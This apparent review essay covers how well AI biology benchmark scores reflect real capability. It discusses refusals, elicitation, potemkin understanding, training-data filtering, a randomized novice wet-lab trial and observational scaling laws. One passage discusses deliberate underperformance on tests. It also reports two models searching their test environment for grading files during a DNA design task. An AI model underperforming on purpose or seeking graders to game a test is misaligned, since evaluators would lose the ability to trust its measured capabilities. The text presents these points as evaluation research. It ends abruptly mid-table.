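A low score may be caused by the test software. Reflection AI prompted models to answer in a set form, with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign along with their chosen letters, and the scoring program treated these answers as missing. Reflection AI noticed the problem and removed the sign before scoring. Otherwise, the scores would have understated what those models knew.

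Refusals are a bigger obstacle in biology than in most subjects because developers train models not to help with dangerous work. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on the human pathogen test, but SecureBio found that it did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. Counting refusals as wrong would put Opus 4 near the bottom of the ranking. Leaving them out compares the two models on different questions, and the ones Opus 4 answered may have been easier. Neither method shows what Opus 4 would have scored if it had answered every question.

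Safeguards outside the model can have the same effect. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, which is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk biology work, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. A biology score for Fable 5 could therefore understate what the underlying model knows. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoided part of this problem.

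Outsiders often can't tell how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' published safety reports and finds that all of them were weak at listing elicitation conditions in detail. Scores in two such reports may differ because one developer gave its model more time to reason.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case because the resulting score looks the same as one caused by ignorance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how they will be graded. A model would need to do this to fail strategically, but students also do it before exams when they want to do well. During a computer-based DNA design task, Reflection AI saw Beam and another model search their test environment for grading files. The models found nothing useful, and they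 were apparently trying to do well rather than fail.

Further training can help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that changes a finished model so that it can no longer process a chosen subject normally. Biology scores fell considerably, but the effect quickly wore off when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no special biology content. The model still had the knowledge, which an evaluator relying on the first score would have missed.

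### Correct definitions and failed applications

A model that can define a concept correctly may still not understand it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) first explains why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can expose every misunderstanding. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and will also write faulty haikus.

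The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the legendary sham villages, if it agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone set but disagrees with it elsewhere. Exams designed for people are therefore valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

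Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Across the seven models, 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether an example fit the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

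The paper gives failure rates of 55% for classifying, 40% for generating and 40% for editing. The models got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong, but the researchers doubled that rate so that random guessing would count as 100%. The other two are ordinary error rates. For generating, the rate ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.

One objection is that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding, since a student who can recite the quadratic formula can't necessarily use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required a model to make several correct classifications to pass. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

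A more serious weakness is that the paper has no human scores on the same tasks. The researchers reply that the tasks aren't too hard, and they give examples of model failures that no person who understood the concept would make. The examples are convincing individually, but they don't show how often people would fail the tasks. Some of the psychology questions use posts from an online advice forum, and experts decided which bias each post showed. A person could define the sunk cost fallacy well and still disagree with the experts about a particular post. The paper's definition rules out the possibility that such a person understands the fallacy.

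Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automatic method. A model that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. The researchers told it to make some of the answers slightly wrong. Its grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time (the paper doubles this figure too, to 62%). The researchers call their result a lower bound because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. But it could also include cases where a model understood the concept and only failed to write a suitably wrong answer.

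The study is good evidence that language models can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it correctly. It's much weaker evidence about how often this happens in biology today, because none of the 32 concepts is biological and all the models date from early 2025 or before. Some biology tests already measure something closer to using knowledge than reciting it. In VCT, the model has to work out what went wrong in an experiment, and OpenAI now uses a version of ProtocolQA in which the model has to write its own answer. Cai points out, however, that VCT covers only a single exchange, while real troubleshooting takes a long conversation.

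### Training a model without the biology

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* compares models trained with and without the biology data, so it directly tests whether knowing biology makes a model more capable in general.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They listed 6,178 technical terms typical of papers on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a final, higher-quality portion. A weak filter treated the main data the same way, but in the final portion it used a small trained classifier to keep documents that only looked suspicious. All the models, filtered or not, trained on the same amount of text.

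| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, shortcut questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

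Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests, and the filtered models scored about that when the options were hidden. They kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance when the options were shown, though clues left after the cleaning may explain some of that. The average score on the four general tests was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

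The seven-point rise on LAMBADA shows that single training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the filter's purpose. But the researchers tried four combinations of filters, and biology scores fell by at least six points with each one on both versions of the test. They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. Extra practice on nearly 99,000 of these questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' biology scores by about two points each, so the gap stayed about the same.

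The filtered models' low biology scores also didn't come from suppressed knowledge. Training on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't raise their scores. They still scored well below the unfiltered models after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens from papers on the missing subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues got a different result when they put the missing text in the prompt. They had an AI model write 1,000 difficult questions from the summaries of 1,000 biology papers, then tested each model with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and use it to answer a question. A model with a search tool might therefore do much better than it does on a closed-book test. The researchers add that a person could often use the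 same search tool directly, so the model's contribution may then be small.

The experiment shows that a correlation between biology knowledge and general ability need not be causal. Removing the knowledge barely changed the general scores, so general ability on these tests didn't depend on it. Among ordinary models, the two probably rise together because they share causes. Filtering the training data breaks that pattern, so a predictor fitted on ordinary models will be wrong for a filtered one. On the full WMDP biology set, the strong filter lowered the score from 52.8% to 39.9%. For a drop of that size, the straight line fitted to the invented models A to E would predict an agent test score about 15 points lower, but the filtered model's general scores suggest no such loss.

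Extending these general scores to agent scores is still an extrapolation, because the four general tests consist of short questions and small models without instruction training can't carry out long tasks. The experiment therefore separates one simple capability only from several other simple ones. It also removed only a narrow part of biology, and removing all of science might well damage a model's general reasoning. Finally, it tested whether biology knowledge affects general ability but not the reverse, and a generally stronger model may learn more biology from the same text.

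The conclusion also applies only to general ability. Knowing biology facts could still help a model succeed at work that uses them directly, such as guiding someone through a virology experiment.

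## Whether biology scores predict success in the laboratory

AI companies can't directly test how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they use biology scores, along with other tests on less dangerous material, to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed what eight companies had published about their tests for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on the subject.

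Ho and Berg concluded that a model with low scores probably adds little risk, but that high scores are "highly ambiguous". By mid-2025 the best models had overtaken human experts on most of the published question sets, so companies with a leading model seldom had a low score to show that it added little risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which is a much weaker claim than saying the danger was real. Ho and Berg thought this uncertainty largely justified the decision.

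Tests other than question sets might have been more conclusive, but the companies described them too briefly for outsiders to judge. One Anthropic trial measured how much a model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The baseline score, for people using only the internet, was 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline, or 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether any result could have reached the threshold.

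Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September it concluded the same about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2.

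Question sets now matter less to these decisions than tests run with people. In its published outside review of the judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out how heavily Anthropic relied on tests run with people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May.

Anthropic asked experts to use Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged what mattered, for example by overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work. If Anthropic had relied only on how much help the experts thought they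 had received, the model would have looked far more dangerous.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2, because it was only modestly better than its predecessor. But Mowshowitz worried that, as scores rise a little with each release, somebody will eventually find a way around a later model's remaining weaknesses. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's method would catch that change in advance, and complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have met the threshold.

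None of these tests shows what happens when someone takes a model's advice into a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course on language models before the researchers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

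The researchers chose leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and used them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to METR (2026), one of these models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. If a high biology score meant that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, these models should have been able to.

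Participants' five tasks were measuring liquids with a micropipette, growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks represent building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used models.

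The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only | Chance of a gap this favourable to the models if they had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 76% |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 5.9% |
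| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 2.5% |

On the main measure, the group without models did better by one person. The models' best result was in cell culture, where the group with models did better by 13.5 percentage points and succeeded about six days earlier. The 13.5-point difference narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. It met that standard among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after the random assignment, and because the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for how many they made.

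After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling. The analysis gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

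The researchers also divided every task except pipetting into steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final completion of cloning. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because participants had to pass the earlier steps in a task to reach the later ones. A group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps even if the models give no further help.

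### How much nine completions can show

When planning the trial, Active Site assumed that 18.8% of people with the internet alone and 40.4% of people with models would complete the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only nine people in total completed the tasks, and with so few completions even a strong effect can look like chance. Five of the nine were in the internet group, so the other group would have needed at least 13 completions, more than two and a half times the rate, for the difference to be significant on the researchers' statistical test.

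Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If the models had tripled the odds, the trial would have detected the effect 73% of the time. So the models could have helped a great deal with the full sequence without the trial detecting it.

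The trial gives stronger evidence about the accuracy of earlier forecasts. Experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) had predicted, on average, that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The 95% interval for the model group's true rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so 27% was far too high. It is less clear whether the forecasters also overestimated how much models would help novices. Their forecasts implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62.

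The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates somewhat. The forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial found that models increased success fivefold, they would associate that with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

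The trial also can't establish a correlation between biology scores and laboratory success, because all the models were among the best of mid-2025 and participants could switch freely between them. It tests a cruder prediction, that a model that beats experts on written questions will make beginners much better at the corresponding laboratory work. It found no sign of this for the core sequence as a whole.

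### Where the advantage disappeared

A participant with an expert-level model may fail because they don't get the model's best advice, because its advice is wrong, or because they can't carry it out. The trial contains some evidence of each of these problems.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial who wrote the METR account, points out that the trial measured a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Benchmark questions are precise and usually written in an expert's vocabulary. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Many virology benchmark questions include an image, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded one. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens.

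People who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that extra use doesn't help, because the estimate was very imprecise and people may have asked more questions because they were struggling.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems done entirely on computers. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts with internet access on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

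A medical trial led by Andrew Bean found something similar. Language models working alone identified the conditions in a set of cases far more often than people using language models did. A benchmark that tests only the model can't measure this loss, however good its questions are.

Poor use of the models probably doesn't explain all of the laboratory result, though. Zhang's novices were also imperfect users, and models still multiplied their accuracy by about four, while the combined estimate for the laboratory tasks was a factor of only 1.4. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but their 95% intervals don't overlap. Some of the advantage must have been lost in the steps after those a computer-based test covers.

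The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials in the cloning task, where participants had to work out which ones they needed. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often.

When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that models would raise the success rate by 27 percentage points in cloning and by only five in cell culture. Instead, the models appeared to help most with cell culture, and the internet group completed cloning slightly more often. It was reasonable to expect more help with cloning, since much of it consists of reasoning about sequences, which a language model can do. One of the benchmarks the researchers had used to choose the models was also about cloning.

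In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. Even someone with perfect laboratory technique would have failed by following this advice.

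Rodriguez and colleagues were responding to a popular explanation for the trial's result, which is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or knowledge that people can't easily put into words. One kind, somatic tacit knowledge, comes from physical practice and includes the feel of handling a pipette and the ability to see that cells look unhealthy. If novices mainly lack this kind, a model could score 100% on every written test and still not help them much.

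The trial offers some support for this. So many participants failed the pipetting task at first that on the second day the researchers introduced a lower standard for moving on to other tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which makes sense if watching someone work teaches more than reading about it. Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

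But cell culture is strong evidence that tacit knowledge isn't an insurmountable barrier. Sterile technique and judging cells by eye are standard examples of skills that a student is supposed to learn from a mentor. Nobody taught the participants these skills in person, yet more than half of the internet group still succeeded at cell culture. Ho and Berg had already suspected that sceptics overstated the problem. They noted that expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge isn't physical, so a written test can cover part of it.

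Models seemed to help with cell culture, which needs physical technique and clear instructions, but not with cloning, which needs exact reasoning about DNA. This contrast suggests that wrong advice hindered participants at least as much as poor physical technique did. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because participants could choose which tasks to attempt, the researchers released the tasks at different times, and too few people completed cloning for a small difference to mean much. Still, wrong advice would be a more worrying explanation than a lack of tacit knowledge, because developers can correct a model's mistakes about DNA much more quickly than people can acquire laboratory skills.

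The trial differed from a real attempt to build a weapon in ways that could make it overestimate or underestimate the danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified the cloning. Before the trial's results came out, Ho and Berg had warned that a study of this kind could overestimate the danger for these reasons. They added that it could also underestimate the danger, because real attackers may be more determined and have much longer than eight weeks. Participants in the trial also couldn't study the subject outside their sessions or ask another person for help.

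### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Researchers have since learned mostly about the advice newer models give, and less about what people achieve with that advice in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. The 2026 models recommended the correct DNA fragments and the correct method where the mid-2025 model had got both wrong. If bad advice was a large part of the problem in 2025, a repeat of the trial with current models should find a bigger effect, especially in cloning. If participants with accurate advice still failed at cloning about as often as people with only the internet, a lack of physical skill or poor use of the models would look like a much more important cause.

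Newer models still have trouble with decisions that depend on judgement. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench*, a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, from 20 decisions in the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. For each decision, they gave an AI agent the records that existed at the time, asked it to choose the next step, and graded its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%.

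The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. So an agent can know a fact, and answer questions about it correctly, without recognizing when it matters. Biology questions usually don't test this recognition, because the question itself directs the model's attention to the problem. Neither novice users nor physical lab work can explain the low scores, because neither was involved.

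The 40% score is only a rough measure. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, ran each agent only once on each of 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's score is 34% to 48%. The criteria also reward agreement with the original laboratory, even though a different experiment might sometimes have been just as good. But Anthropic noticed a related weakness when experts used Mythos 5.2, which did not reliably identify which technical details were important. Both findings concern 2026 models, and close relatives of these models outscore experts on written biology tests by wide margins.

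Models' ability to give accurate practical advice has therefore moved closer to their knowledge of biology, but their ability to choose well still lags far behind the advice they give. Only another trial can settle whether novices now do better in the laboratory.

Righetti wants such trials about twice a year, so researchers can keep checking what the benchmarks mean. During the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, developers released four new frontier models. Companies typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so they would still use benchmarks for each release, and the most recent trial would help them interpret the scores. This arrangement assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. It can do so for a model that runs on its own computers, but not for one like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download and keep.

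Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money for such trials, since this one took four people's full attention for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of creating the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Trials that bear on Anthropic's CB-2 threshold would be even harder to run, because researchers would have to recruit teams of experts instead of students and decide what counts as success in research that nobody has done before.

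Righetti says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. Researchers could therefore test whether biology scores predict laboratory success by assigning one group a model with mediocre scores and another group a model with excellent ones, then comparing how many tasks each group completes. But if the weaker model's users completed the core tasks 6.6% of the time and the stronger model's users 12% of the time, the trial would need about 490 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use fewer people if they chose easier tasks or counted completed steps, but they would then be measuring something less like the ability that worries people.

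## Predicting agent scores from ordinary benchmarks with observational scaling laws

Agent tests need no human participants, whereas a laboratory trial comparing two models may need almost a thousand. Researchers can therefore run an agent test on dozens of models and check how closely the results follow the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method that much of the later work builds on.

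A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers usually find one by training several models of different sizes in the same way, which is expensive. Using an existing family of public models costs less, but most families come in only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead combined data on about a hundred existing models from many developers. They called the results observational scaling laws because they observed the models without training them.

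Some developers get much more ability than others from the same amount of computation, which makes it hard to combine model families in one analysis. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced computation with a measure of each model's ability, calculated from its scores on ordinary benchmarks.

### From a table of scores to a prediction

The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues' main table covers 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for short programming problems, three tests of common sense, one of truthfulness and one of multilingual ability. Fewer than 1% of the scores were missing, and the researchers estimated those from the rest.

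The next step, principal component analysis, reduces the eight columns to a few. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In this table, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores and the first three together explained about 97%, so three numbers per model could replace eight with little loss of information.

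Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, because every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The second contrasts mathematics and programming with common sense, and the third mostly reflects programming. But the analysis doesn't rescale the benchmarks, so benchmarks with more widely spread scores have more influence. GSM8K has a weight of 0.55 in the first component, while the truthfulness test has only 0.08. The 80% figure is good evidence of a general factor among these eight tests, but weaker evidence of a factor that covers abilities in general, since none of the eight is an agent test.

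The researchers then related the components to training computation, which they estimated as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens it trained on. For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation, with an R-squared above 0.9, but the slopes differed greatly between families. Ten times as much computation raised the first component by 0.52 in Llama 2 but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family also from Meta.

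The high R-squared means less for families such as Llama 2, which has only three models. The second component was much less regular, with an R-squared close to 1 in several families but 0.08 in Qwen1.5 and zero in Falcon.

Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve that predicts the harder score from the components. Three equations describe the whole method:

B(i, m) ≈ γ(i) · S(m)

S(m) ≈ θ(f) × log C(m) + ν(f)

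ln[E(m) / (1 − E(m))] ≈ β · S(m) + α

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m, f, i | a model, the family it belongs to, and an ordinary benchmark |
| B(i, m) | the model's error rate on that benchmark |
| S(m) | the model's capabilities: a short list of numbers, one per component |
| γ(i) | the benchmark's weight in each component |
| C(m) | the computation used to train the model |
| θ(f) | how efficiently the family turns computation into each capability |
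| ν(f) | the family's starting level on each capability |
| E(m) | the model's error rate on the harder test, between 0 and 1 |
| β, α | the weight of each capability on the harder test, and a constant |

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the products. The left side of the last equation is the log-odds of an error. Using log-odds turns the logistic curve into a straight line. The researchers predicted accuracy instead of error, which only reverses the signs. They also let the curve start slightly above zero, because even a very weak model can score some points.

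The strongest assumption is in the last equation, which doesn't include the model family. If two models have the same components, the method predicts the same agent score for both, whoever made them and however they were trained.

### A worked prediction

Suppose an analyst uses three ordinary tests and two components, and has already fitted everything on weaker models. Two stronger models, G and H, then take the same three tests.

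| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weaker models | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Weight in component 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight in component 2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model G | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Model H | 95% | 70% | 30% |

Model G is 30 points above average on every test. Its first component is 0.3 × (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 0.5, and its second is 0.3 × (−2/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) = 0.1. The same calculation for model H gives 0.5 and −0.2. The two models are equal on the general component, but H scores higher on knowledge and lower on programming.

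Suppose the fitted equation for the log-odds of success on an agent test is 4 × (component 1) + 4 × (component 2) − 3. Model G's log-odds are then −0.6, which corresponds to a predicted score of 35%. Model H's are −1.8, or 14%.

Multiplying the weights through gives mathematics and programming a weight of 4 each, and knowledge a weight of 4 × 2/3 − 4 × 2/3 = 0. The knowledge score therefore adds nothing once the other two are known, though on its own it could still predict agent scores well among most models. For a model like Model H, it matters whether the knowledge score is used alone or with the other two.

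None of this used training computation, which an analyst needs only to forecast the score of a model that nobody has trained yet. If ten times as much computation adds 0.3 to component 1 in G's family and doesn't change component 2, a larger version of G trained with that much computation should score 65% on the agent test. If the gain in component 1 is only 0.2, the forecast is 55%.

### The test on GPT-4 and Claude 2

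To predict agent scores, Ruan and colleagues switched from base models to post-trained models. They used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. For each, they held out the top-scoring tenth of the models and fitted the curve on the rest. The models to predict were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

In the final version of the paper by Ruan and colleagues, the mean squared errors on held-out models correspond to typical errors of about 1.5 percentage points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. On the models used for fitting, the typical errors were 1.9 and 1.7 points. So the AgentBench prediction was as accurate as the fit, but the AgentBoard error was more than three times as large as in the fit. Both predictions were extrapolations, because the held-out models scored more than ten points higher than the models used for fitting.

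That is a good result, but it depends on very few models. The paper lists 27 for the two agent tests together. Judging by the groups of models on its charts, at most 24 had AgentBench scores and at most 17 had AgentBoard scores. Each curve has five adjustable numbers, and the researchers tested the extrapolation on only GPT-4 and Claude 2. They usually use computation and model size as baselines, but these weren't public for those two models, so the agent predictions had no baseline for comparison.

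The predictions also used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. They are therefore evidence that researchers can estimate a new model's agent score after running the simple tests on it, but not that researchers could have forecast GPT-4's agent score before GPT-4 existed.

Another worry is that the researchers chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions across most of their experiments. In one experiment, they predicted stronger base models' scores on GSM8K when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The typical held-out error was 14 points with one component, 9 with two, 7 with three and 17 with four. The fourth component improved the fit on weaker models but made predictions for stronger ones much worse. An analyst who had to choose the number of components without seeing the held-out scores might have made much less accurate predictions.

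Ruan and colleagues partly answered this worry by publishing their fitted curves in May 2024 and testing them on 20 base models released by that September, including Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open models. With these models in the test set, the typical error on GSM8K with written reasoning was about 8 points, compared with 21 for predictions from computation. Without written reasoning, the error was 5 points, compared with 9 from computation, but it had almost doubled with the addition of the new models. The method's predictions were also more accurate than those from computation on tasks where other researchers had thought ability emerged too suddenly to predict. However, all of these checks used short tasks rather than agent tests.

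### What the weights imply for knowledge tests

Ruan and colleagues converted their fitted curves into a weight for each ordinary benchmark, as in the example with models G and H.

| Ordinary benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.42 | 2.28 |
| ARC-C (common sense) | 0.82 | −0.31 |
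| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

With a weight of 2.63, a programming score ten points higher raises the log-odds of a model's predicted agent score by 0.26 if its other scores stay the same. This would raise a predicted agent score of 30% by between five and six points.

The researchers conclude that programming is especially important for agents. It has the largest weight on both tests, which makes sense because agents often act by writing commands. But general knowledge has nearly as much weight on AgentBench and almost none on AgentBoard, while the reverse is true of mathematics.

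The tasks in the two collections may need different abilities, but it is at least as likely that we can't tell from the data. Scores on the seven benchmarks rise and fall together, so many different sets of weights would fit a couple of dozen models about equally well. The seven weights also come from only three fitted numbers, so a benchmark can get a large weight just because it resembles another one that matters.

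A knowledge test score alone will therefore probably predict agent scores among models with the usual mix of abilities, mostly because it reflects the general component. It is unclear whether adding it to programming and mathematics scores improves the prediction. A biology quiz is narrower than a general knowledge test, and none of the benchmarks in the table is specifically about biology.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dual-use biology data show why a broad set of benchmarks is safer than a biology score alone. Strong filtering caused a small drop in MMLU, which, using the AgentBench weight, would lower a predicted agent score of 30% by less than one point. An evaluator who wants to estimate how a model will do as an agent, but has time for only two or three short tests, should start with programming.

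### Forecasting agents before they exist

Other researchers have since adapted the idea. For example, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and a method called PACE uses selected questions instead of whole benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to forecast agents' capabilities a year or more ahead without needing any scores from the new model.

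The researchers began with 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks, none of them an agent test. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each predictor on the earlier groups and tested it on the next. The typical error in predicting one benchmark was 6.8 points using the first principal component of the others, 10.2 points using computation and 14.6 points using release date.

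Pimpale and colleagues also tried Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers and the chosen model's rating rises. These ratings predicted benchmark scores with a typical error of 8.0 points, almost as well as the first component.

But nobody knows a future model's first component or its rating. The researchers therefore compared six complete methods that start from either release date or computation. Two of the methods go straight to the benchmark score. The other four first forecast the component or the rating with a straight line, and then convert it into a score with a logistic curve. For leading models, the typical errors in percentage points were:

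| Intermediate step | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
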